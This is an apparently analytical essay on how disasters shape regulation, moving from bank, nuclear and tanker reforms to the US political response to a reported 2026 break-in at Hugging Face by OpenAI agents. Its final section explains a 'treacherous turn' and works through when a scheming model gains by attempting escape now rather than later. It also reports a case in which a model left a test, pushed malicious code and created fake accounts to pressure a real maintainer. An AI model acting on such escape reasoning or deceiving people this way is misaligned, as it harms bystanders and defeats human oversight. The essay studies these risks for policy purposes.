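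Krawiec's *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* examines who met with regulators about the Volcker Rule in the 15 months before they published a draft. Financial institutions had 351 meetings. Unions, public interest groups, the rule's Senate sponsors and others who might have argued the opposite case had 31, compared with 27 for JPMorgan Chase alone. The public sent thousands of letters, but 91% of all comments were copies of one form letter, and few of the other citizens' letters discussed how to define the banned trading. Hedge funds, which might have welcomed limits on banks that competed with them, mostly asked regulators to protect their own business with banks.

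Other parts of the act attracted similar lobbying. Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks' three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013) counts 2,118 meetings over three years between three agencies and the most active financial firms and trade groups, and 153 with consumer and reform groups. By July 2013, regulators had missed 175 of the 279 deadlines that had passed. Delay helped the banks because they could keep making money from practices the rules would ban, and a friendlier Congress might be elected in the meantime.

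Meeting counts measure companies' effort rather than their success. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, looked for results in share prices. When the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) published a proposed rule, firms that had met with it beforehand gained tens of billions of dollars in market value beyond what their usual performance predicted. They also outperformed their most similar competitors, though by a smaller margin. Firms that only sent written comments did not outperform similar competitors. Libgober cautions that the meetings may not have caused the gains. For example, a firm may ask for a meeting because it already has more at stake.

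Some of Dodd-Frank's provisions changed a good deal after 2010.

| Part of the reform | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Supervision of derivatives dealers | Regulators raised the proposed threshold from $100 million to $8 billion, which exempted 85% of the companies they had planned to cover |
| Volcker Rule | Regulators finished it in December 2013, well over a year late, and loosened it in 2019 and 2020 |
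| Limits on bankers' pay | Regulators proposed a rule in 2011 and later withdrew it |
| Stricter rules for large banks | In 2018, Congress raised the size at which they apply automatically from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | It draws its money from the Federal Reserve to protect it from budget fights, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum by almost half |

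The 2018 change contributed to the March 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the looser approach it adopted after the 2018 law had made its supervision less effective.

Even so, large banks are much stronger than they were. The best single measure of their strength is the ratio of common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* give this ratio for 32 large banks.

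| Date | Common equity ratio |
|---|---|
| Early 2009 | 5.2% |
| Mid-2010, just before Dodd-Frank | 8.8% |
| End of 2024 | 13.2% |
| Early 2026 | 12.4% |

The Federal Reserve changed its definition of the ratio during this period, so the comparison is inexact. The banks also made almost half of the improvement before Dodd-Frank became law, after regulators began testing their finances and pressing them to raise money. Still, the results of the 2026 stress test are reassuring. The Federal Reserve estimated that a severe global recession would cost these banks about $700 billion but would not push their combined ratio below 11.2%, more than twice its level in early 2009.

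The reform did not make the largest banks much smaller. Brookings' *The big four banks* (2016) puts the four largest banks' share of US banking assets at 52.5% in 2008 and 51.2% in 2014. Fortune's *By every measure the big banks are bigger* (2013) reports that the five largest made 42% of bank loans, up from 38% before the crisis. These findings are compatible because the big banks grew during the crisis by buying failing competitors and then roughly kept their share.

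Regulators were still revising the rules 16 years later. In September the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 to average each bank's stress test results over two years and to invite comments every year on its scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes the requirements steadier and may do no harm. But the yearly comments give banks a regular chance to influence a test they have to pass, and few other people are likely to take part. Officials were also considering whether to adjust the dollar thresholds in some rules every five years (EconoTimes, 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Banks wanted the thresholds for stricter capital rules to rise with the economy, which would mean fewer banks grow into those rules (Bautzer, 2026, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*).

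### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) lists INPO's four programs: evaluating plants, training staff, analyzing incidents and helping plants improve. INPO's inspectors grade each plant, and the industry's chief executives see the grades but the public does not.

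INPO's members have a strong reason to police one another, even though industry bodies are often reluctant to punish their own members. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must share the bill if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and adds that insurance would be nearly impossible to buy for a plant outside INPO.

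Safety improved considerably. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted about 530 unplanned reactor shutdowns in 1985 and about 52 in 2007. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because regulation became stricter at the same time. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* describes substantial changes to the commission's rules, and the commission now stations inspectors permanently at the plants.

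Neither set of inspectors caught everything. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that the commission had left some "high priority" safety issues unresolved for nearly 20 years. In 2002, during a shutdown that the commission had let the owner postpone, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid.

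AI developers could set up a similar body, but they don't have the same reason to make it strict. A developer doesn't have to pay for a competitor's disaster and may gain from it, as the Tempe crash showed with self-driving cars.

### Twenty-four years to replace the tankers

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers to have double hulls, which are two layers of steel with a gap between them. A collision can tear the outer layer without releasing the ship's oil. In 2009, the double-hulled tanker SKS Satilla hit a submerged oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico and spilled nothing, according to NOAA's *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014).

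But the act gave owners until January 1, 2015 to retire the last single-hulled ships. Some could keep operating through that year if they unloaded at deepwater ports or transferred their oil offshore. The schedule saved owners from scrapping many ships early, but it also kept single-hulled ships in service. One of them, the Athos I, struck an anchor near Philadelphia in 2004 and spilled more than 263,000 gallons, according to The Maritime Executive's *A Final Farewell to Single Hull Oil Tankers*.

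Spills still fell sharply. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that less oil spilled than in earlier five-year periods. Offshore Energy's *US Barge Industry Praises Phaseout of Single-Hulled Vessels* reports that the barge owners' trade association later claimed a 99.6% fall in spills from tank barges. The association had an interest in praising its members, but the decline itself is not in doubt.

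Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in a 2011 study of accidents that a double hull reduced the size of a spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. But double hulls can't explain all of the improvement, because spills fell while many tankers still had single hulls. The act also increased owners' liability and made them plan for spills, which gave them reason to be more careful with old ships too.

WorkBoat's *Shipper support was key to OPA 90's success* reports that shippers and barge operators came to embrace the act, although some family-run companies had feared the cost of double hulls would put them out of business. The United States also persuaded other countries to adopt similar standards, so the law changed tankers around the world without stopping any oil trade.

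### The case for partial reform

These results are a serious objection to the view that such reforms are a victory for industry. If the danger comes from how companies carry out an activity, a government can remove much of that danger without banning the activity. For example, double hulls on tankers keep oil out of the sea, and extra capital at banks protects depositors and taxpayers.

Winning over established companies may also be necessary to pass a law and keep it. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research showing that the more legislators vote against a law, the more likely a later Congress is to amend it. The Oil Pollution Act passed its final votes without opposition, and its hull requirement survived the full 24 years. Dodd-Frank passed the Senate 60 to 39, and Republicans began trying to weaken it almost immediately. But by 2013, the banks themselves apparently preferred a diluted Dodd-Frank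 to repeal, partly because repeal would have created new uncertainty.

Partial reform would be enough for some AI failures. A rule requiring developers to monitor their internal tests properly could prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face without stopping development.

The argument is weaker for misaligned AI. If nobody knows how to correct the misalignment, better monitoring may only delay the harm while developers build more capable systems. The reform could also make a later halt less likely by persuading the public that the government had dealt with the problem.

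### Reforms that changed an industry's core

Congress has sometimes gone further. Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, and a Senate investigation revealed that some large banks had sold their customers bad investments. The Banking Act of 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall, gave banks a year to choose between taking deposits and issuing securities (shares and bonds). J.P. Morgan & Co. chose to keep taking deposits, and in 1935 several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

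Even this law had some support inside the industry. Winthrop Aldrich, who ran Chase National Bank, backed the separation, which threatened J.P. Morgan's business more than Chase's. The separate securities firms that the law created then had their own reason to keep banks out of their market. Regulators began to loosen the separation in the 1980s, and Congress repealed most of it in 1999, after 66 years. The case fits Patashnik's argument in *Reforms at Risk* that reforms last when they destroy the old political arrangements around a policy.

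In 1935, after a large group of electricity companies collapsed, Congress also passed a law to break up the holding companies that controlled utilities across many states. The law lasted until 2005. In both cases, people kept their bank accounts and their electricity. A government can fundamentally change an industry without depriving the public of its services if it targets how companies combine or expand.

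### How to judge an AI law

Wilkinson and colleagues find that most efforts to govern AI stop at transparency, risk categories or voluntary restraint, and few try to limit the development of the most capable systems. Readers can use the signs in the table to judge new laws, including the national rules that OpenAI favored in 2026.

| What to check | Reform around the core | Reform of the core |
|---|---|---|
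| What developers have to give up | They publish safety plans, report incidents and train the next model on schedule | They may not train or release models above a limit unless they can show that the models are safe |
| Who sets the limit | An agency decides later, after consulting developers | Congress writes it into the law |
| When it takes effect | After several years, or only for future models | Within months, including for models already in use |
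| Who checks | Developers, or auditors whom they choose and pay | Officials with secure funding who can test the models themselves |
| What happens to other controls | The law overrides stricter state laws or blocks lawsuits | Those controls remain |
| Who would defend the law later | No organized group would lose much from repeal | Some companies or workers would lose business or jobs |

The first row matters most, because a developer can satisfy strict auditors and still build whatever it had planned. A law can also do well on one sign and badly on another. The Oil Pollution Act's hull deadlines, for example, were set in the statute, so no agency could extend them, but the last one was 24 years away.

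Writing a fixed limit into law is especially risky for AI because better training methods would soon make a cap on computing power too loose. Congress could address this by letting an agency lower the cap but requiring a new vote to raise it.

Companies' plans can help show whether a reform constrains them. If the largest technology companies kept building data centers for larger models after a new AI law passed, they would presumably not expect the law to stop them from training those models. Share prices would react sooner but are harder to interpret, since investors may have expected the law.

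## The political response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

By early December 2026, almost five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law in response. That is a short time to judge by, since Birkland looked for a disaster's effects over two years. The bills before Congress grew stricter during those months, even though attention to a disaster usually fades.

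### The kill switch bill

Two House members, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the break-in and to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. But the posted draft is dated July 13, before Hugging Face had told anyone about the attack, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out. As Kingdon's theory predicts, the sponsors already had a solution, and the break-in gave them a problem to attach it to.

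The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has these main terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Companies | Those that offer a covered AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| AI systems | Those that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop |
| Permanent duties | Keep the ability to shut the system down or cut off its users, and report incidents within 15 days |
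| Incidents that let the government act | The system resists a shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitors, pursues a goal nobody intended, or does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Who gives the order | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Appeals | To the secretary within 48 hours, during which the order stays in force, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
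| Fines | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order |

The draft might not have covered either of that summer's incidents, though the sponsors say the bill addresses both. In June, human researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the draft's list of incidents doesn't include that. In July, the agents were taking a test, and the draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could reply that the agents left the test once they entered Hugging Face's servers. But most of them ran on an unreleased model, and the draft applies to technology that a company offers to outsiders. According to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, Lieu promised a stricter bill on models that companies have not yet deployed.

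The fines may also be too small. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so the highest fine would cost it about 11% of its revenue. A developer that expected to win its appeal might pay rather than comply, unless a judge ordered it to stop. The Next Web reports that other critics fear the Trump administration, which had spent the year fighting Anthropic, could use shutdown orders as a political weapon.

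A second bipartisan bill appeared the same day. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make large developers undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. One co-sponsor cites the break-in "just this week" in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), but this bill also came out of an older legislative package. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power attached. The bill lost support among Democrats and safety advocates because it would also override state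 laws on AI development for three years.

### A summer without hearings

Congress then left for its summer recess. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported on September 4 that 20 representatives had signed a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings with AI executives. A congressional staff member said such requests had vanished "into the August recess void", and Irwin found no committee preparing a hearing. The Senate was away until September 14, and House leaders had just cut two more weeks from the calendar so that members could campaign.

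OpenAI acted before Congress did. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). Sixteen days later, on September 3, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which Irwin describes as much more capable than earlier models and harder to monitor.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI safety laws at about this time. According to LaCasse, one requires the state to designate independent organizations to assess new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither includes a kill switch provision. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so they too predated the break-in. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted oversight of frontier AI by October, according to AEI's *Regulating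 the Frontier* (2026). This resembles the pattern Baumgartner and Jones describe, in which people who fail in one institution try another.

### The Senate talks of September

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned within a week of Irwin's article. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports. Several other current and former employees of the two companies also spoke out.

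The Senate responded quickly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a safety bill the following week. The negotiators were Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws.

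OpenAI was urging Congress to "act now", and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes the company as the most supportive of these talks. OpenAI may well have wanted stricter rules, but it also stood to gain from replacing many state laws with a single national one.

The talks soon ran into opposition from the president and the Speaker. On September 14 Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch the next day. By September 16 the window before the November elections was "essentially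 shut", according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). By then the Republican senator John Kennedy was proposing a kill switch that companies would control themselves, because he thought nothing larger could pass.

On September 29, after less than three weeks of momentum, Cruz and Klobuchar said that the talks were at a standstill and that their committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

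Investigations went slowly too. Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer his questions about the break-in. Sanders arranged a closed briefing for legislators with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the only one of these bills that would impose a general halt. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, and pause advanced AI development in the meantime. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The sponsors also wanted a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

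### A blocked bill and a White House lunch

Also on September 29, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, and one objection is enough to block such a request. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would be part of the Commerce Department, set enforceable standards and get access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

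The 30-day rule might have made a difference that summer. If it had covered the internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in late May, the board would have known about it by the end of June, before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges", wanted any law to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, and warned against losing a race with China. These were substantive objections, and Cruz was still negotiating his own bill, but his veto alone stopped the measure in a single day.

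Trump and Johnson had lunch that day with executives including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. When a reporter asked why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Trump and the executives then signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and says it might make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Senator Brian Schatz, who supported Warner's bill, asked whether companies preparing to go public would put safety ahead of their share price.

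### Promises and private drafts

The White House did a little more after the lunch. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI's dangers and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. In early December it gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

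In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still asking for the unpublished details of the government's system for testing new models, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain them. In November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the administration had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the break-in made the tests stricter.

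OpenAI stopped work again that autumn, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It then cut its most advanced training off from the live internet and began reviewing each model before it moves from research to staff use and then to release.

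These pauses are useful evidence that a leading developer can interrupt its most advanced work and recover. They are much weaker evidence that it would accept a halt ordered by a government, because OpenAI chose what to stop and when to restart, and neither pause lasted more than two weeks.

Anthropic preferred a law with narrower emergency powers than the government had used against it in June. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that rule, the Commerce Department probably could not have taken Fable 5 offline with a letter. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates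 called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws.

OpenAI's leaders went further at the end of November. In The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree to limit how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Brockman's support is notable because he was a major donor to Leading the Future. But the proposal is only for an agreement among companies, and nobody has settled how to measure the limits.

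### Polls and the November elections

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. They published the figure two days after OpenAI's admission, so the institute had probably asked the question before the public knew whose agents were responsible. The October poll in which most Americans said AI was developing too fast came after the break-in. So did a poll published in December by the newsletter Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

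These polls asked different questions, so they can't show how much the break-in changed people's minds. They do suggest that Congress wasn't held back by a lack of public support. Support for a kill switch was about as high as support for the gun background checks that the Senate rejected in 2013. It is also just as easy to give, because a kill switch doesn't affect voters until someone uses it.

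Donations to AI's defenders were slowing before the election. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) found that Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the third quarter, while groups that favored AI safety rules had become major funders. Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), industry-funded groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but AI seems to have decided few races beyond some local contests and ballot measures.

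The result therefore does not show how voters judged the break-in. But in Sabatier's theory, an election can shift power between coalitions even when voters decide it on other grounds. Maria Cantwell, who wants "constant oversight" of frontier models, was in line to replace Cruz as head of the Commerce Committee.

### Three stricter bills

Three bills before Congress in early December went well beyond July's proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

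| Bill | Who would test the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding safety standards, make developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allow limits on how fast AI abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | Require government approval before each release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | Require less than the other two, with no binding federal safety standards |

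None of these proposals would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have, and Senate negotiators wanted to do so in September, so the industry had lost ground on one of its main demands. But Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, did not sponsor the revised one.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to reforming the core of the industry. It would let officials limit how quickly a developer's models improve, or how much computing and other resources go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill also responds to the break-in more directly than the Kill Switch Act, because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release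 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems".

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the main rules would begin in September 2028, more than two years after the break-in. The bill had one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

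Legislators were finding other reasons to be angry with AI companies. At a Senate hearing on December 3, they asked Jensen Huang whether Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China. That scandal may weaken the industry's allies, but it could just as easily take up the time of people who would otherwise work on safety.

### Did the break-in or the resignation matter more?

The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation and warning influenced senators more than the break-in by 700 agents did. OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in on July 21, and more than six weeks later Irwin could find no committee planning a hearing. Serious Senate talks became public within days of the resignation, and LaCasse reports that people close to the talks said the resignation had largely motivated the bill.

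There are several reasons for caution. The account comes from unnamed sources. The Senate was in recess for most of the earlier period, so senators had little chance to respond to the break-in with a quick bill. OpenAI and METR did not publish their detailed reports until August 26, and on September 4 Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May. The Thune–Klobuchar bill also built on one the same two senators had worked on in the previous Congress.

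The break-in clearly influenced some legislators on its own. In mid-September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that rogue agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do.

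The break-in and the resignation probably reinforced each other. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, also resigned with a public warning in May 2024, but nothing like the break-in had happened yet, and Congress paid much less attention. By September 2026, anyone warning about losing control of AI could point to a recent example. The break-in was technical and had few sympathetic victims, so someone had to explain why it mattered. This supports Elmore's view that people have to understand a warning before they will act on it. Theories about focusing events leave out part of this explanation, because a resignation does no harm and would not count as one.

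### How the break-in scores on Birkland's conditions

| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| Sudden | Partly. The attack took days, but the public learned about it in stages over five weeks |
| Rare | At first. By September other AI break-ins were in the news |
| Harmful, or a sign of greater harm | Yes, but almost entirely as a sign of greater harm |
| Concentrated on one place or group | Yes, though the main victim was an AI company |
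| The public and officials learn of it together | Mostly, for OpenAI's role. OpenAI had known about earlier incidents for weeks |

The break-in was a fairly weak focusing event. It caused no deaths or lasting outage, and it left no large group of victims to lobby Congress. The weak political response is therefore poor evidence about what would follow an AI disaster that shut hospitals or cut off power.

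The federal response fell between no change and reform that leaves the core alone. Congress enacted nothing, and the White House added a voluntary accord and a deadline for hiring auditors. California's laws are similarly limited reforms. Nobody withdrew a product because of the break-in, and the only halts were ones OpenAI imposed on itself. The coalition that protects AI held together but did not get stronger, since it won no new legal protection and lost ground on state laws.

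### Is the coalition cracking?

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. OpenAI lobbied for mandatory rules, and donors stopped giving to the industry's largest super PAC. Some Republicans also moved toward regulation, including Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for much technology law and in October backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

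The break-in did not cause all of this. Already in May, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that efforts to block regulation had gone wrong for the people behind them.

The opposite reading is that the coalition gave up very little. It let people discuss strict bills, but none passed, and developers kept releasing stronger models. By September the most determined opponents of binding rules were politicians rather than AI companies. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes politicians in Washington resisting executives' warnings. Trump and Johnson wanted fewer restrictions than some of the companies did, mainly because they feared losing to China. A company can safely call for regulation, perhaps sincerely, while the president is preventing it.

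The second reading fits the results better so far, although the first may prove a better guide to 2027. AI companies have split over what rules they would accept, but no bill has come close enough to passing to show whether they would also split over a halt. The Sanders–Casar bill would test this, and Hashim and Irwin think even this radical position is gaining support.

In January the Democrats will take over the House calendar and the Senate committees, which were two of the obstacles in September. The Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto will remain obstacles.

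## Misaligned AI systems as participants in the political response

AI systems might influence what governments do after an AI disaster, because officials, campaigners and investigators already use them to examine evidence and write arguments. The oil rig and reactors involved in Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima had no such role in the political response. If some of the AI systems were misaligned, they could affect which disasters people see and how they respond. Much of this is conjecture. Researchers have measured how persuasive AI is and how often models break rules in tests, but there is no known case of an AI system lobbying a government to keep itself running.

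### Why visible disasters may come from weaker systems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. Joe Carlsmith quotes this definition in *Scheming AIs* (2023). The argument that such a system would avoid visible harm until then has four premises:

1. The system has long-term goals that its developers did not intend.
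2. It understands that people would retrain it or shut it down if they discovered those goals.
3. It can judge fairly accurately whether it would survive their response.
4. It expects to gain more by waiting than by acting now.

If all four conditions hold, the disasters people see will come from other systems, which are too weak to plan ahead, bad at judging their chances or unwilling to wait. People may then draw the wrong lesson. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the hypothetical example of a terrorist who tricks an AI model into helping make a biological weapon. The developer could reply that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick, and so use the disaster as a reason to build more capable AI.

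Developers could also select for hidden failures by accident. When a model misbehaves, they often retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. They can only do this with failures they notice, so the remaining failures will tend to be hard to see.

In an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith expects fewer warning shots as AI systems become more capable, whether or not developers have learned to control them. A year without incidents would then be weak evidence of safety. This also makes the argument hard to refute, because its supporters can treat more incidents as a sign of danger and fewer as a sign of concealment.

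### When waiting would not pay

The fourth premise is doubtful for today's models, because developers replace them so often. Let p be the chance that an attempt to escape human control succeeds now, and q the chance that a later attempt succeeds. Let w be the chance that the system, or a successor with the same goals, still exists by then. If a failed attempt ends its chances, the system does better by waiting when:

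wq > p

Suppose p is 1% and q is 50%. Waiting is then better as long as w is above 2%. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months with a successor that has different goals might put w at 1%. It would then do better to act at once, even though it would fail 99 times out of 100, probably in view of its developers. A model that expected its successors to share its goals would have much more reason to wait.

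The third premise could fail too. Current models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so a model might be able to take over a company's servers but badly misjudge how people would react. Human leaders start wars they go on to lose, and an AI system could make the same kind of mistake.

### The model that invented supporters

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests give models access to the open internet and switch off some safety filters. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

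The maintainer refused. The institute knew of no resulting harm, but it had never seen unprompted "deception of this severity" against a real person, according to Out-Law News. An AI system that can use fake accounts to invent supporters for a piece of code could also invent them for a policy.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why the incident happened. The researchers recreated it in a simulation and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when asked directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

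Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was a simulated character. For example, it cited as evidence a project file that showed only that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favored carrying on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

Mythos 5 was one of the most capable models in the world, and it attacked a stranger in a way that people could easily discover. It therefore doesn't fit the picture of a patient schemer. Its behavior shows that strong systems, as well as weak ones, can cause visible harm.

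The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models almost never did, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of the runs checked for it. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models behave better or have become better at recognizing tests. The selection argument predicts this kind of uncertainty, though it does not show that the newer models are hiding anything.

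### How AI would enter the response

The argument that AI could influence politics after a disaster also depends on four premises:

1. People use AI to investigate the disaster, draft the response and argue about it.
2. Some of the systems they use favor keeping AI running.
3. What those systems write changes people's beliefs or decisions.
4. Nobody notices the slant in time to correct for it.

Good evidence already supports the first premise. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a program to distinguish human from AI writing and applied it to British and Swedish parliamentary documents.

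| Documents with at least one paragraph flagged as AI-written | Before ChatGPT | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| Written statements to the UK Parliament | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (January to April 2026) |
| Motions in the Swedish parliament | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

The early figures are almost certainly false positives, so the real increase is about 13 percentage points in Britain and 8 in Sweden. The researchers found no document that disclosed the use of AI. In the United States, *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the style of congressional press releases changed quickly between 2021 and 2025. This change is consistent with AI assistance, but it can't show that AI wrote any particular release.

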